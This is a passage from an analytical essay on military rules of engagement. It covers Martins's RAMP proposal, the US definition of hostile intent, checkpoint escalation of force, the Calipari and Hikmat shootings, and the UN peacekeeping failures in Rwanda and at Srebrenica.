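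Many ROE are too general to support a criminal charge, but a commander can issue a particular rule as a punitive order. Martins cites two cases from Panama in 1990, where a division commander had ordered his infantry not to chamber a round unless contact with an enemy or a criminal was imminent. A soldier under that order must judge whether contact is imminent, knowing that a court may later disagree. Martins thinks when violations look like crimes, soldiers lose the initiative that armies want from them and come to see military lawyers as prosecutors instead of advisers.

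The model also does not account for stress. Martins writes that once shooting starts, soldiers follow principles that "repetitive or potent experiences have etched into their minds". Written rules can therefore help mainly through training beforehand. But soldiers tended to receive the rules for peacekeeping and similar missions only after a crisis had begun, when the best opportunity to train had passed. Army lawyers still accepted Martins's point about stress in 2020.

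Some of Martins's evidence is weaker than his argument. He relies on S.L.A. Marshall to show how reluctance to shoot loses battles. Marshall reported that most of the American infantrymen he interviewed in the Second World War never fired their weapons, but Martins acknowledges that other researchers have challenged the data. Reluctance to shoot is still a real danger, but Marshall's figures aren't reliable enough to estimate how common it is.

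### The RAMP rules

Martins wanted to replace the legislative model with a training model. Every soldier would learn one set of standing rules on the use of force, the same in every unit, and practice applying them before any deployment. The word RAMP helps soldiers to remember the four rules:

- R is for return fire. A soldier may always use necessary force to repel an attack, and he should aim his shots.
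- A is for anticipate attack. He may use force first, but only if he sees clear indicators of hostile intent.
- M is for measure the force. If time and circumstances permit, he should use only as much as he needs to protect lives and accomplish the mission.
- P is for protect. He may use deadly force to protect human life and any property that his commander has designated, but not to protect other property.

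Martins also wanted the use of force to become one of the common tasks in which every soldier trains. Instructors, including military lawyers, would write scenarios ranging from peacekeeping to war. Soldiers would rehearse them, play the different roles, and explain their instructions back to the instructor. A headquarters preparing for an operation would then add to the standing rules in a standard format, so that soldiers had only a few new things to learn. He also proposed a system of alert conditions for ROE.

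This moves the thinking about cases to an earlier time, as Kaplow says rules do, but it puts the results into soldiers' habits instead of a longer text. The supplements would still depend on officers following their own procedures. The marines in Beirut already had four alert conditions, each with a list of required actions. On the day of the bombing, the guard posts did not meet the published requirements for either of the two conditions that might have applied.

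### A code or a set of prompts

RAMP is not a complete code. R and P come closest to rules in Kaplow's sense, because a soldier usually knows when someone is shooting at him, and a commander can list the protected property in advance. P is also a limiting rule. It forbids a soldier to kill a thief to save a crate of rations that nobody has designated, but it does not specify how else to stop the theft. A and M are standards. They remind a soldier to look for signs of an attack and to consider using less force, but he will do either well only if he has practiced.

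Martins seems to have intended this. He wanted soldiers to assimilate the rules into their judgment, and he says his article is "not a statement about the moral or ethical thing to do". His position is close to Hooker's.

RAMP would have pointed Mowris to the right answer. Asir had not attacked anyone or shown clear signs that he was about to, and no life was at stake. But M could mislead a soldier who had only memorized the letters, because a warning shot looks like a way of measuring force and the four rules do not explicitly forbid firing one to stop a fleeing man. A soldier who had rehearsed this situation with an instructor who told him to let the man go would be less likely to fire. In Beirut, A would have allowed the sentries to shoot when the truck hit the wire, but their rifles would still have been unloaded.

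An opponent could say that training on scenarios only moves the code from the card into the training, because the instructors also have to think of the cases beforehand. Marines had trained this way in Beirut. According to the U.S. Marine Corps history, officers of the unit that held the airport in early 1983 repeatedly drilled their men on the ROE, with "what if" sessions meant to cover every contingency. A different unit was there in October. Its commanders expected parked car bombs, and the guards' instructions covered searches of vehicles at the gates but not a truck driving through the fence. Drilling on those instructions would not have prepared a sentry to shoot at the truck.

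Yet the sentries recognized the truck as a bomb even though their instructions did not cover it. McDowell compares this kind of ability to perception. Scenario training may also improve it, if soldiers learn to recognize threats that no instructor has thought of. Two incidents cannot settle whether it does, but experiments on shooting decisions can test it.

Training can also teach the wrong thing. If soldiers under stress follow repeated or powerful experiences, then Mowris's most recent training was watching his platoon leader fire into the air during a chase. RAMP would need instructors who understood it better than his platoon leader understood the five pages.

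Maynard's *Rules of Engagement in Ground Operations* took up Martins's diagnosis several years later and gave more attention to who writes the rules. Maynard, a Canadian colonel, wanted operations officers to draft ROE with advice from lawyers. He cited NATO's experience in Kosovo, where legal advisers drafted the rules, which reflected what was legally acceptable more than what ground troops needed. He also wanted ROE training for commanders and their staffs as well as front-line troops, and reported that Canada had none for commanders and staffs. Beirut and Somalia support him on training, since the colonel who ordered the rifles empty in Beirut and the lieutenant who fired into the air in Somalia needed it at least as much as the men they commanded.

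## "Hostile intent": a judgment written into the US standing rules

The US standing rules of 2005 would have allowed firing on the truck at Beirut airport, because they let soldiers shoot at someone who shows hostile intent, even if he has not yet attacked. But this requires a soldier to judge what another person is about to do, often within seconds.

### What the definitions leave open

The full definitions of hostile act and hostile intent cover more than an attack or the threat of one. A censored copy of the rules, which the Department of Defense (2023) released after a freedom of information request, defines a hostile act as "an attack or other use of force" against any people or property that officials have designated. Both definitions also include force, or the threat of it, that would "preclude or impede" US forces in their mission or duties.

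Huntley (2014) writes in *Balancing Self-Defense and Mission Accomplishment in International Intervention* that soldiers can usually recognize a hostile act. The definition still has borderline cases. A crowd that shoves its way past a roadblock uses force and impedes soldiers in their duties, but nobody would conclude that the soldiers may fire on it with machine guns. The crowd is protected by the separate requirement that a response not exceed what the situation requires, which soldiers also have to judge.

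Hostile intent is harder to judge because nobody can see it. Huntley, a Navy lawyer, compares the soldier to a prosecutor who must prove a defendant's intent from circumstances that might be innocent. In his example, a patrol enters a town and sees a man using a mobile phone. The man may be asking whether to bring home milk or preparing to set off a bomb in the road ahead. Huntley expects the soldiers to consider whether the enemy has used this tactic in the area, what intelligence they have, and how the man looks and behaves. If the evidence makes an imminent attack more likely than not, they may shoot.

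"Imminent" is also open to interpretation. After British forces destroyed the American steamboat Caroline in 1837, US Secretary of State Daniel Webster demanded that Britain show a necessity of self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". According to *A Kinder Gentler, Machine Gun Hand* (Swearingen, 2015), customary international law eventually accepted this principle. The standing rules are looser: "Imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous." Suppose soldiers watch a man bury a bomb beside a road that their convoy will use the next morning. Webster's test would probably require them to try something else first, such as arresting him, but under the standing rules they could argue that the threat is already imminent.

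The rules base the decision on the facts "known to US forces at the time" and allow people "at any level" to make it. A private can therefore decide that an attack is imminent, and he can be wrong without breaking the rule. Even if the man with the phone had no hostile intent, a soldier who had good grounds for suspecting him acted within his orders.

In their guidance for operations at sea and in the air, the drafters told commanders to use their "best judgment" and wrote, "No list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent." This comes close to the philosophers' claim that codes are always incomplete, though it covers only one concept. The drafters still wrote lists of examples, most of which the Pentagon withheld from the released copy, and they warned that their chart of hostile signs in space operations was not a "checklist". For aircraft, they also listed reasons for doubt.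 The crew may be lost, in distress or defecting, or hijackers may have taken control.

### Status and conduct

Soldiers do not need to judge intent when they fight a declared hostile force. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, as Swearingen explains, an American could lawfully kill any uniformed Iraqi soldier, even one who was asleep or eating. An Afghan farmer became a legitimate target only through his actions, such as firing a rocket-propelled grenade at a convoy.

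The two are easy to confuse because the word "hostile" is used for both. An officer-training card from Arkansas Tech University has one entry for "hostile forces", an invented enemy whom cadets may attack on sight, and another for "hostile actors", whom they may attack only for what they do. A soldier who hears "hostile" over a radio may not know which one the speaker means.

This confusion came up after marines killed 24 Iraqis at Haditha in November 2005, five from a taxi and 19 in nearby houses, minutes after a roadside bomb had killed another marine. At the squad leader's trial, his former platoon commander, William Kallop, testified that once marines declared a house "hostile" they could use any force against it, including tanks and aircraft, without distinguishing fighters from civilians. A Marine lawyer told the court that this was wrong (Los Angeles Times, 2012). The standing rules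 support the lawyer. They allow people or forces to be declared hostile, not buildings, and they require US forces to follow the law of armed conflict, which protects children in a house however the marines describe the house.

Kallop may have been defending himself as well as his men, but officers with less at stake also struggled with the terms. Dominic Corabi, a Marine platoon commander, testified at a hearing for one of his snipers that before deploying to Iraq he had asked senior officers to clarify "positive identification" and "hostile intent" and got no answer. His men worried that others would second-guess their decisions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Snipers' killing rules unclear, officer says*.

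### Turning intent into steps

Armies try to make the judgment easier with escalation of force, a sequence of steps that runs from a signal to a lethal shot. It began as a way to control crowds. In one version, which Swearingen gives as "Shout, Show, Shove, Shoot, Shoot", the soldier shouts a warning, shows his weapon, pushes the crowd back, fires a warning shot and finally shoots to wound or kill. In 1997, American soldiers in Bosnia used warnings, warning shots and blows with their rifle butts to hold off an angry Serb crowd at a police station for a day, without deadly force.

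At a checkpoint, the steps help soldiers find out whether the driver of an approaching car is a bomber or just hasn't noticed them. In Bosnia, the soldiers already knew that the crowd was angry and used the steps to discourage it. Soldiers at a checkpoint signal with a light or a flare, then fire a warning shot, then shoot at the tires or engine, and shoot at the driver only if the car keeps coming. Lines on the road can fix where each step begins, so that a soldier only has to see which line the car has crossed and no longer has to judge the driver's intent. This is what Kaplow meant by settling a rule's content in advance, and a machine with a radar and a clock could follow the sequence.

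Crossing the last line is good evidence of an attack only if innocent drivers rarely do it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one car in 10,000 carries a bomb and one innocent driver in 100 misses every signal. For each bomber who crosses the last line, about 100 harmless cars will cross it too. If better signs cut the misses to one driver in 1,000, about ten harmless cars will still cross for each bomber. Soldiers applying the same rule would kill ten times as many innocent people at the badly marked checkpoint as at the better marked one.

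In Afghanistan, the NATO-led force wrote a 13-page escalation procedure that included a two-page flow chart. According to Gualdoni (2012) in *The Law of War*, the soldier first decides whether there is a threat, then whether he needs force to deter it. He must also consider the wider effects of using force, identify possible harm to civilians and their property, think about switching to another weapon, and keep reassessing. The chart organizes his thinking, but deciding whether there is a threat is the same judgment that the word "intent" already required.

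Gualdoni, who served three combat tours with the Michigan National Guard, also describes commanders who restricted the lower steps. During riots over the burning of Korans, someone in a crowd outside an outpost in northern Afghanistan threw a grenade that wounded ten soldiers. The outpost's commander had his men fire warning shots near the crowd and use non-lethal munitions while they treated the wounded. His brigade commander rebuked him in writing for doing so without permission. The sequence was supposed to give soldiers alternatives to killing, but it works badly if the milder steps need approval from someone who isn't there.

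### The shooting of Nicola Calipari

On the night of 4 March 2005, the Italian intelligence agent Nicola Calipari was on his way to Baghdad airport with another agent and Giuliana Sgrena, a journalist whose release from kidnappers he had just secured. US soldiers at a roadblock fired on the car. Calipari threw himself across Sgrena and was killed. She and the other agent were wounded but survived.

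The American investigator, Brigadier General Peter Vangjel, found that the soldiers had acted within their ROE, according to the Los Angeles Times (2005). In the American account, they shouted, shone a light and fired warning shots before they fired at the car. The Italian investigators agreed that nobody had killed Calipari deliberately, but they blamed stress, inexperience and fatigue, as CBS News' *Italy Chides U.S. Soldiers* reported. They also found confusion about the rules for checkpoints, according to JURIST's *Italy report says US shooting of agent in Iraq unintended* (2005). The NZ Herald quoted a passage from their report describing soldiers who reacted "instinctively and with little control".

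The dispute was partly about what happened, not only about how to apply a vague word. In the Italian version, which RFE/RL summarized, the car was moving at moderate speed and stopped as soon as a light hit it, and the soldiers then fired into it without further warning. The soldiers broke their own sequence if that version is right, but followed it if the American version is. Timestamped video from the roadblock would have settled much of the dispute.

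But neither would have settled whether the warning was good enough. The Italian driver remembered the light and the gunfire as only seconds apart, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Dueling views of the Sgrena shooting*. A driver at 50 miles an hour who takes two seconds to understand a light travels nearly 150 feet before braking. Soldiers can follow every step in order and still leave him no time to respond.

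The US report acknowledged that there were no signs or lights ahead of the soldiers' position to warn the driver, and the warning signs were in storage. Three concrete barriers half blocked the road. The Italians thought this fell far short of the norms for a roadblock. Human Rights Watch (2005) explains one reason the Americans could disagree. US procedures called for an alert line, a warning line and a stop line at a checkpoint, but not at a "blocking position", which is what the soldiers were manning that night. A driver in the dark cannot tell which he is approaching, and he needs the same warning at either. The most rule-like part of the system failed to protect him because the rule did not cover blocking positions.

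The American verdict cleared the soldiers under the rules they had, but the recommendations came closer to the Italian view and implied that those rules were poor. Vangjel found no evidence that the soldiers had trained for blocking positions before they reached Iraq, where departing troops trained them for ten days. Two days before the shooting, a bomb at a checkpoint had killed two soldiers from the same unit. His report recommended telling Iraqis how to behave at checkpoints, using a clearer signal, and requiring soldiers to consider what a driver can see.

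### The death of Aqilah Hikmat

US rules in Afghanistan required positive identification, meaning a soldier had to be reasonably certain that his target was legitimate. The Army tested this standard in the case of Sergeant First Class Walter Taylor.

On 21 July 2011, a bomb hit a vehicle in Taylor's platoon, which cleared explosives from roads in Wardak province. The blast badly injured five soldiers, and insurgents fired on the platoon from the hills and from two white cars. The white cars fled, and a black car drove into the same area. Someone said over the radio that the black car was hostile. Several soldiers opened fire without knowing who had spoken, according to testimony reported by Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for the US military. They killed an 18-year-old man and his 16-year-old cousin and wounded the man's father. The platoon leader, Second Lieutenant Jeremiah Paterson, called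 a cease-fire about 20 seconds later because he saw no need to shoot at a stopped car, whether or not its occupants were hostile.

Minutes later, Taylor and others approached the car, following a copper wire of the kind that insurgents used to set off bombs. The wire seemed to lead to the car but ran past it. A figure in bulky black clothing got out and moved toward the trunk, and Taylor shot her within seconds. She was Dr. Aqilah Hikmat, the head of obstetrics at a nearby hospital and the mother of the dead man. The family had been driving home from a wedding.

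The Army charged Taylor with negligent homicide and dereliction of duty, and he faced up to three years in prison. The prosecutor argued that Taylor had fired too long after the situation had become "controllable" and too soon after seeing Hikmat. Taylor's lawyer replied that the question was whether he had acted reasonably on what he knew in those seconds, Stars and Stripes reported. An officer who had worked on countering roadside bombs testified that a car bomb could have an effective radius of 600 to 800 meters, which would have included most or all of the platoon.

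The witnesses did not agree on how sure a soldier had to be. Paterson said the platoon had trained on "reasonable certainty", but he also agreed that he would shoot if he were "51 percent" sure, according to Stars and Stripes' *Pre-trial hearing for soldier who killed Afghan civilian continues* (2012). These standards are not obviously the same, since few people would say they are reasonably certain of something they think is 51 percent likely.

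Soldiers who watched the same scene also judged it differently. Several saw no threat from the car. Sergeant Nicholas Wilson thought Hikmat was a threat when she got out, but testified that he initially held his fire. According to Gualdoni, Wilson also shot, which is consistent with Wilson's testimony if he only hesitated. Either way, the rule didn't require him to fire as soon as he thought it allowed him to.

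Lieutenant Colonel Alva Hart, who conducted the hearing, recommended dropping the case. He rejected two damaging pieces of evidence about Taylor's state of mind, including an unrecorded statement in which Taylor supposedly said he had been "out to get somebody". In his report, which Stars and Stripes quoted, Hart wrote that positive identification was "only possible in hindsight". He also wrote that it required only reasonable certainty based on the information at hand. The two remarks are consistent only if the first is about who Hikmat really was and the second is about what Taylor could reasonably believe. Hart concluded that a reasonable person might well have seen a threat. In August 2012 the brigade commander dismissed all charges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Criminal charges dismissed against soldier in Afghanistan shooting* (2012).

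Taylor's case does little to support McDowell, because the rule gave the right answer on the true facts, and a machine with those facts would have spared Hikmat. The difficulty was the one Hooker describes, of telling whether the rule applied. A machine with only the platoon's information would have had to interpret a wire, a bulky dress and a movement toward a trunk, and might have done worse than Wilson.

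The earlier shooting deserves more attention than it got at the hearing. Taylor fired after making several observations of his own, whereas the soldiers who killed the two young people relied partly on an unidentified voice. A rule against firing on an anonymous report would have been easy to write and check, and even a frightened soldier could have followed it by asking who was speaking. Following it would sometimes take time that a platoon doesn't have. But it would limit the damage from a single bad judgment, because one soldier's guess could no longer convince the whole platoon.

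### Self-defense and attack

In *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* (2016), Gary Corn, an Army lawyer, argues that the trouble starts with the legal theory behind the standing rules. The self-defense rules grew out of Cold War guidance for warships. An attack on a US warship is plausibly an attack on the United States, so it made sense to borrow the law on when a state may defend itself, including the phrase "inherent right" from the UN Charter. The rules then applied the same framework to individuals and small units. Corn gives the counterexample of an infantry platoon guarding a food-distribution point during disaster relief. If armed bandits try to steal the food, the platoon may have to shoot, but it is not exercising the nation's right to go to war.

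In Corn's view, this borrowing has done harm in two ways. As the United States took a broader view of when a state may strike first, the authority of a soldier at a roadblock also grew. The words "inherent right" also led many in the military to believe that each soldier has a natural right to protect himself that no commander can limit. Huntley reports that some critics cited this right when they objected to the 2005 rules, which allowed unit commanders to restrict individual self-defense.

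Corn replies that a soldier on an operation uses force as an agent of the state, so his authority to defend himself should come from the domestic and human rights law that governs state agents. When the soldier attacks someone for his status as an enemy fighter, the law of armed conflict applies instead. Corn thinks the pressure of fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan blurred the line between these two kinds of force, and that soldiers came to treat self-defense as a way of attacking.

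His main example is First Lieutenant Michael Behenna, who took a detainee to a remote place in Iraq, held a pistol to his head during an unauthorized interrogation, and shot him. Behenna said the man had thrown a piece of concrete and lunged for the gun. A court-martial sentenced him to 25 years, later reduced to 20, and an appeals court held that he had lost the right to self-defense by assaulting the man first. Thirty-seven retired generals and admirals asked the Supreme Court to overturn the conviction. They argued that people serving in a combat zone should not automatically lose that right because of unauthorized conduct.

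Corn is persuasive about Behenna, whose own crime created the danger. But the case is better evidence of what the retired officers believed than of how the standing rules work in an ordinary shooting. Taylor would have had much the same defense under the law that governs police, where the test also tends to be what an officer could reasonably believe. Corn's proposal would do more to correct men like Kallop, because it would separate the question "Is this person about to attack us?" from "Is this person an enemy fighter?", though a soldier would still have to answer the first from a few seconds' observation.

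### Whether the standard should stay open

The best argument for leaving hostile intent undefined is that enemies adapt. A sergeant who led another route-clearance platoon in Wardak testified that his men would be on top of the insurgents for a week or two, and "then overnight they'd change up". A list of warning signs written in spring would have missed the bombs insurgents were using by summer, and insurgents who learned what was on the list could have avoided those signs. An open standard lets a soldier respond to a threat that no headquarters has seen, and spare a man who shows every sign a list might include but is plainly lost.

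On the other hand, an open standard gives poor guidance beforehand and unpredictable verdicts afterward. In the Haditha hearings, the Los Angeles Times (2007) reported, the defense insisted that the marines had followed the ROE and the prosecution insisted that they had violated them. Taylor spent a year under investigation for a decision that Hart found reasonable. Gualdoni proposes convicting soldiers only if they acted with malice, a standard he finds in the Union army's Civil War code. This would spare men like Taylor, but it would also remove a reason to take care, and it wouldn't help a soldier decide whether to shoot.

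Civilians also need to know the rules. A driver can obey a sign that orders him to stop, but he cannot know how to avoid seeming hostile if nobody has told him what soldiers treat as hostile intent. Other people's attacks may also put him at greater risk. Insurgents hit Taylor's platoon with 16 bombs between January and October 2011, injuring 38 men and killing two. Such experience is useful evidence, and Huntley expects soldiers to use it, but it makes the same gesture more dangerous for an innocent person who lives in a more violent district.

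To put the rule into software, a programmer would have to replace "reasonable certainty" with a number, and could not find the right one by arithmetic alone. If a car bomb would kill ten soldiers and shooting a suspect would kill one person, a machine that minimized the expected deaths of innocent people and soldiers would fire once the chance of a bomb passed about 9 percent. Most of the people it shot at that threshold would be harmless. Requiring reasonable certainty makes soldiers accept some extra danger so that fewer civilians die by mistake. How much danger they should accept is a moral question, and the standing rules leave each soldier to answer it for himself.

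## Rwanda 1994 and Srebrenica 1995: peacekeepers who did not use force

United Nations peacekeepers in Rwanda and Bosnia had some authority to use force, but mostly did not use it while killers murdered people who had come to them for safety. The soldiers who shot Osman Asir, Nicola Calipari and Aqilah Hikmat failed in the opposite way, by killing people who posed no threat. About 800,000 people died in the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The massacre that followed the fall of Srebrenica in July 1995 killed at least 8,372, according to Global Issues' *UN establishes International Day of reflection for Srebrenica genocide* (2024).

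### A rule that required force

In August 1993 the Rwandan government and a rebel movement, the Rwandese Patriotic Front, signed a peace agreement. In October the UN Security Council created a small force, UNAMIR, to help carry it out. Its commander, the Canadian Brigadier-General Roméo Dallaire, sent draft ROE to New York for approval on 23 November.

Under paragraph 17 of the draft, "ethnically or politically motivated criminal acts", such as executions and attacks on refugees, would "morally and legally require UNAMIR to use all available means to halt them." Most ROE only permit or forbid force, but this paragraph required it. Human Rights Watch quotes a slightly different wording, which also commits UNAMIR to act against any crime against humanity.

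UN headquarters never formally replied to the draft rules. An independent UN inquiry, set up in 1999 under the former Swedish prime minister Ingvar Carlsson, heard conflicting accounts of whether they were in force. Major-General Maurice Baril, the Secretary-General's military adviser, told the inquiry that headquarters had treated the draft as guidelines. He thought it a good draft, but headquarters had no procedure for approving ROE. Dallaire assumed that the rules were in effect because nobody had objected, and the inquiry found this reasonable. Another senior officer in the mission said that he had ignored them because they did not fit reality. The inquiry's report describes the rules inconsistently. In one passage they allow force only in self-defense, and in another they also allow action to prevent crimes against humanity.

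A programmer encoding these rules for a machine would first have needed to know whether paragraph 17 applied, and the three officers would have given three different answers.

### The arms caches

The Security Council had also limited UNAMIR's mandate, the list of tasks it gave the mission. The peace agreement had envisioned a force that would track down hidden weapons and neutralize armed gangs, but the Council left out the recovery of arms. It asked UNAMIR to contribute to the security of Kigali, the capital, including within a weapons-free area "established by the parties".

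On 11 January 1994 Dallaire cabled New York about an informant who trained the Interahamwe, a militia tied to the president's party. The man had orders to register all the Tutsi in Kigali and suspected that the purpose was to exterminate them. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 in 20 minutes, and he offered to reveal a cache of at least 135 weapons if his family was protected. Dallaire announced that he would act within 36 hours. He asked for guidance only about protecting the informant, so he evidently thought he already had the authority to raid the cache.

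Iqbal Riza, signing for Kofi Annan, who then headed UN peacekeeping, replied from New York that the raid went beyond the mandate. He instructed Dallaire and the UN's political representative in Rwanda to tell President Juvénal Habyarimana what they knew and ask him to act. Riza wrote that the overriding need was to avoid anything that "might lead to the use of force and unanticipated repercussions". Habyarimana promised to investigate but never reported back. The head of his party reportedly ordered the militia's weapons to be handed out faster.

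Dallaire tried again in February, proposing operations against illegal weapons that the Rwandan police and army would support, since neither had the resources to conduct such searches itself. Annan stressed in reply that the Council wanted a weapons-free area established "by repeat by the parties". Dallaire could have answered that his troops could hardly contribute to the area's security while militias filled it with rifles. The United Nations inquiry criticized officials for not going back to the Council to explain that the mandate no longer fitted the danger, but it did not criticize New York's reading of the mandate, since the Council had deliberately weakened the mission's role.

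This is the best evidence that a text was too narrow, although that text was the mandate, not the ROE. Because a cache of rifles is not yet an execution, Paragraph 17 would not clearly have justified the raid.

The caution of UN headquarters also shaped the troops' habits. According to Human Rights Watch, Dallaire repeatedly ordered them to negotiate and to avoid armed force. In late March, after two incidents in which peacekeepers fired their weapons, the commander in Kigali, Colonel Luc Marchal, repeated those orders. If Martins is right that soldiers under stress fall back on what they have practiced, UNAMIR's soldiers were likely to hold their fire, because they had practiced doing so.

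### Kigali in April 1994

On the evening of 6 April someone shot down Habyarimana's plane, and within hours soldiers and militiamen were setting up roadblocks and killing Tutsi and opposition politicians. The next morning Dallaire telephoned Riza to say that he might have to use force to save the prime minister, Agathe Uwilingiyimana. Riza told him that UNAMIR was not to fire until fired upon, which was how the marines at Beirut airport had understood their own rules. This instruction from headquarters was stricter than Dallaire's paragraph 17, which did not require him to wait for a shot. Rwandan soldiers blocked the escort he had sent, found the prime minister in a UN compound and shot her. They also disarmed the Belgian peacekeepers who had gone to guard her, and killed ten of them.

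UNAMIR had posted guards at the homes of other politicians. Ghanaian peacekeepers at the house of the minister Landoald Ndasingwa fled before about 20 Presidential Guard soldiers arrived and shot him, his wife, his mother and two children. At the home of Joseph Kavaruganda, the head of the constitutional court, the peacekeepers stood talking to his abductors with their weapons on a table, according to his wife. The United Nations inquiry concluded that the ROE would have allowed the guards to resist and that some of them lacked resolve. It also accepted that the attackers had studied the guard posts and come in greater numbers. The guards at Ndasingwa's house, about five soldiers, might not have saved his family even if they had fought.

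When the guards of Boniface Ngulinzira, a former foreign minister, heard that soldiers were murdering politicians, they hid him and his family under a tarpaulin in a truck and drove them away, which did not require authority to shoot.

They took him to the École Technique Officielle (ETO), a school where Belgian peacekeepers were stationed and about 2,000 people had taken refuge. Militiamen and Rwandan soldiers waited outside for days. On 11 April French troops evacuated the foreigners but refused to take Ngulinzira. The Belgians then left too, and tried to make the refugees believe they were staying. The men outside massacred many of those left behind, including Ngulinzira. The inquiry called the manner of the departure "disgraceful". Dallaire and his deputy said they had not ordered the withdrawal, and the decision seems to have come from the Belgian command within UNAMIR.

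ROE explain little of what happened at the school, because the Belgian peacekeepers had to decide whether to stay, and ROE do not settle that. They did not have to decide whether to shoot, since the killers had so far stayed outside while the peacekeepers were there.

Two days earlier, New York had sent Dallaire a more revealing cable, asking him to help French and Belgian troops evacuate foreigners. He was to make every effort to stay within his mandate, but could exceed it at his discretion if this was essential to the evacuation. He was not to join in combat except in self-defense. Evacuating a few thousand people with the help of fresh troops was easier than protecting Rwandans for an unknown length of time. Still, the officials who had held Dallaire to the exact words of his mandate in February were able to relax it within three days of the crash, and they did so only for foreigners.

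### "Acting in self-defence" in Bosnia

In April 1993 the Security Council declared Srebrenica a safe area. It was a town of Bosniacs (Bosnian Muslims) under siege by Bosnian Serb forces. Five more safe areas followed. In June, resolution 836 gave the UN force in the country, UNPROFOR, the task of deterring attacks on them. Paragraph 9 allowed UNPROFOR, "acting in self-defence", to respond with whatever measures were necessary, including force, to three things:

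- bombardment of the safe areas
- armed incursions into them
- deliberate obstruction of the force's movements or of aid convoys

Paragraph 10 allowed member states to support the force with air power.

UN Secretary-General Annan reported on what followed in *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999), where he acknowledged that he had run UN peacekeeping for much of the period. He points out that the drafters avoided the words "protect" and "defend".

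Their reference to self-defense makes the paragraph hard to interpret. If it limits the whole list, a peacekeeper may respond to a shell that lands in a street only if the shell endangers him. But he could already defend himself, so the list would add almost nothing. If each item on the list is a separate ground for using force, the reference to self-defense has no effect. Council members disagreed on the day they voted. The Russian representative expected UN forces to stop any attack on a safe area by all necessary means. The American representative expected the Serbs to cooperate, and said that her government would return to the Council if they did not.

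UN officials also changed their reading. In August 1993 they told UNPROFOR that it could call on air power in self-defense and in the three situations on the list. In May 1995 Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali told the Council that paragraph 9 allowed force only in self-defense, though its wording had not changed. The Council could have settled the matter, but its members were divided on his report and did not respond.

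The officer who commanded UNPROFOR in August 1993 had wanted the criteria for air strikes to stay somewhat vague. He argued that if the UN published exact criteria, the warring parties could commit hostile acts just below the threshold. That is a good reason to keep an enemy uncertain about the criteria, but a poor reason to leave one's own officers unsure of them.

### Putting the safety of UN personnel first

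In June 1993 UNPROFOR's force commander estimated that it would take about 34,000 more troops to deter attacks through strength. The Council chose a "light option" of about 7,600, which relied on the threat of air strikes. None of the resolution's sponsors offered more troops at first.

On 25 and 26 May 1995 NATO aircraft bombed ammunition bunkers after the Serbs ignored an ultimatum about their heavy weapons around Sarajevo. The Serbs responded by taking hostage or trapping more than 400 UN personnel, and used some of them as human shields. Yasushi Akashi, the Secretary-General's representative, then instructed the UN commander in Bosnia that, for the time being, carrying out the mandate was "secondary to the security of United Nations personnel". The commander passed this on to his subordinates, telling them to hold positions they could defend and abandon threatened ones in Serb territory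 that nobody could support.

Akashi's instruction responded to a real emergency, and a commander with hundreds of hostages to recover has to be careful. But the instruction ranks one consideration above another without limit, so someone who applied it mechanically would refuse to risk one peacekeeper to save a town. McDowell would expect any such ranking to go wrong in some case. Drafters could have written a better one, though, for example by limiting it to operations that endangered the hostages, so Akashi's instruction is weak evidence that no ranking could work.

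Some units fought under the same mandate. On 27 May Serb soldiers in French uniforms seized a UN checkpoint at a bridge in Sarajevo and captured eleven French peacekeepers. The UN commander of the Sarajevo sector decided that "a line had to be drawn", and French troops retook the bridge. Two French soldiers and one Serb died. In July, when Serbs fired on aid convoys entering the city, UNPROFOR returned fire with light and heavy weapons.

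### The attack on Srebrenica

The Dutch battalion at Srebrenica had about 600 soldiers in the enclave, of whom roughly 300 were infantry. They manned small observation posts that were not designed to stop an attack, and the Serbs had blocked their fuel since February. On 3 June the Serbs attacked one of the posts, and the Dutch commander asked for close air support (air attacks to protect peacekeepers under fire). His request never reached UN headquarters in Zagreb. Someone lower in the chain of command seems to have discouraged it because the Serbs still held hundreds of hostages.

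The Serbs released the last hostages on 18 June. On 6 July they attacked the enclave with tanks and artillery. Shortly before 1 p.m. a tank shell struck the defensive wall of another post, Foxtrot, and a later one hit its watchtower. The Dutch commander again asked for close air support. His superior in Tuzla approved the request and passed it to Sarajevo, where UNPROFOR's chief of staff discouraged it. He believed that the force commander in Zagreb allowed air power only as a last resort and that the situation did not qualify. Two senior officers in Zagreb apparently agreed. The Dutch did not return fire either.

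Even on the narrowest reading, resolution 836 allowed peacekeepers under tank fire to defend themselves, so its wording cannot explain this decision. The obstacle was "last resort", a standard that commanders had added and that a staff officer in another city applied to a post he could not see. A machine given only the resolution and a report of tank fire on a UN position would have approved the request. If it had also been given the added standard, someone would have had to specify what the Dutch had to try first, and for how long.

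That day the Bosniacs asked the Dutch to return the weapons they had given up under demilitarization agreements in 1993. The Dutch commander refused. One of his superiors later defended the refusal by saying it was "UNPROFOR's responsibility to defend the enclave, and not theirs". The Council had carefully avoided giving UNPROFOR that responsibility. In his report to New York on the same day's events, Akashi wrote that UNPROFOR could not defend the safe area.

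On 8 July officers discouraged another request for air support, and the Serbs overran Foxtrot. Bosniac soldiers killed a Dutch peacekeeper. The UN then placed Dutch troops in a blocking position in the Serbs' way and warned the Serbs not to attack it. This avoided the dispute over self-defense, because an advance on the town would now be an attack on peacekeepers. The Serbs ignored the warning on 10 July, and the UN deferred air support. On 11 July, after more confusion about aircraft, the town fell. Two days later Serb forces began killing unarmed men and boys by the hundreds.

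### Words, will and means

There are three competing explanations for why the peacekeepers did not use force in either case: the written rules were too narrow, the rules allowed force but the people in charge would not use it, or the troops lacked the means.

The peacekeepers' narrow written authority explains well why they did not seize the arms caches in Rwanda. It explains much less about their inaction after the killing began, because Dallaire believed that a rule required him to stop executions, and the Dutch at Srebrenica had the right to defend themselves.

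Lack of means explains more of the failure to use force. UNAMIR had asked for 22 armored personnel carriers and received eight, of which five worked. On 8 April most of its units had enough drinking water for only a day or two, and it was shortest of ammunition and small arms. Dallaire judged that he had no force capable of rescuing the captured Belgians. The United Nations inquiry still thought that 2,500 troops should have been able to stop or at least limit the early massacres. It probably meant a better force than Dallaire's, since it also described UNAMIR as almost paralyzed by its lack of capacity.

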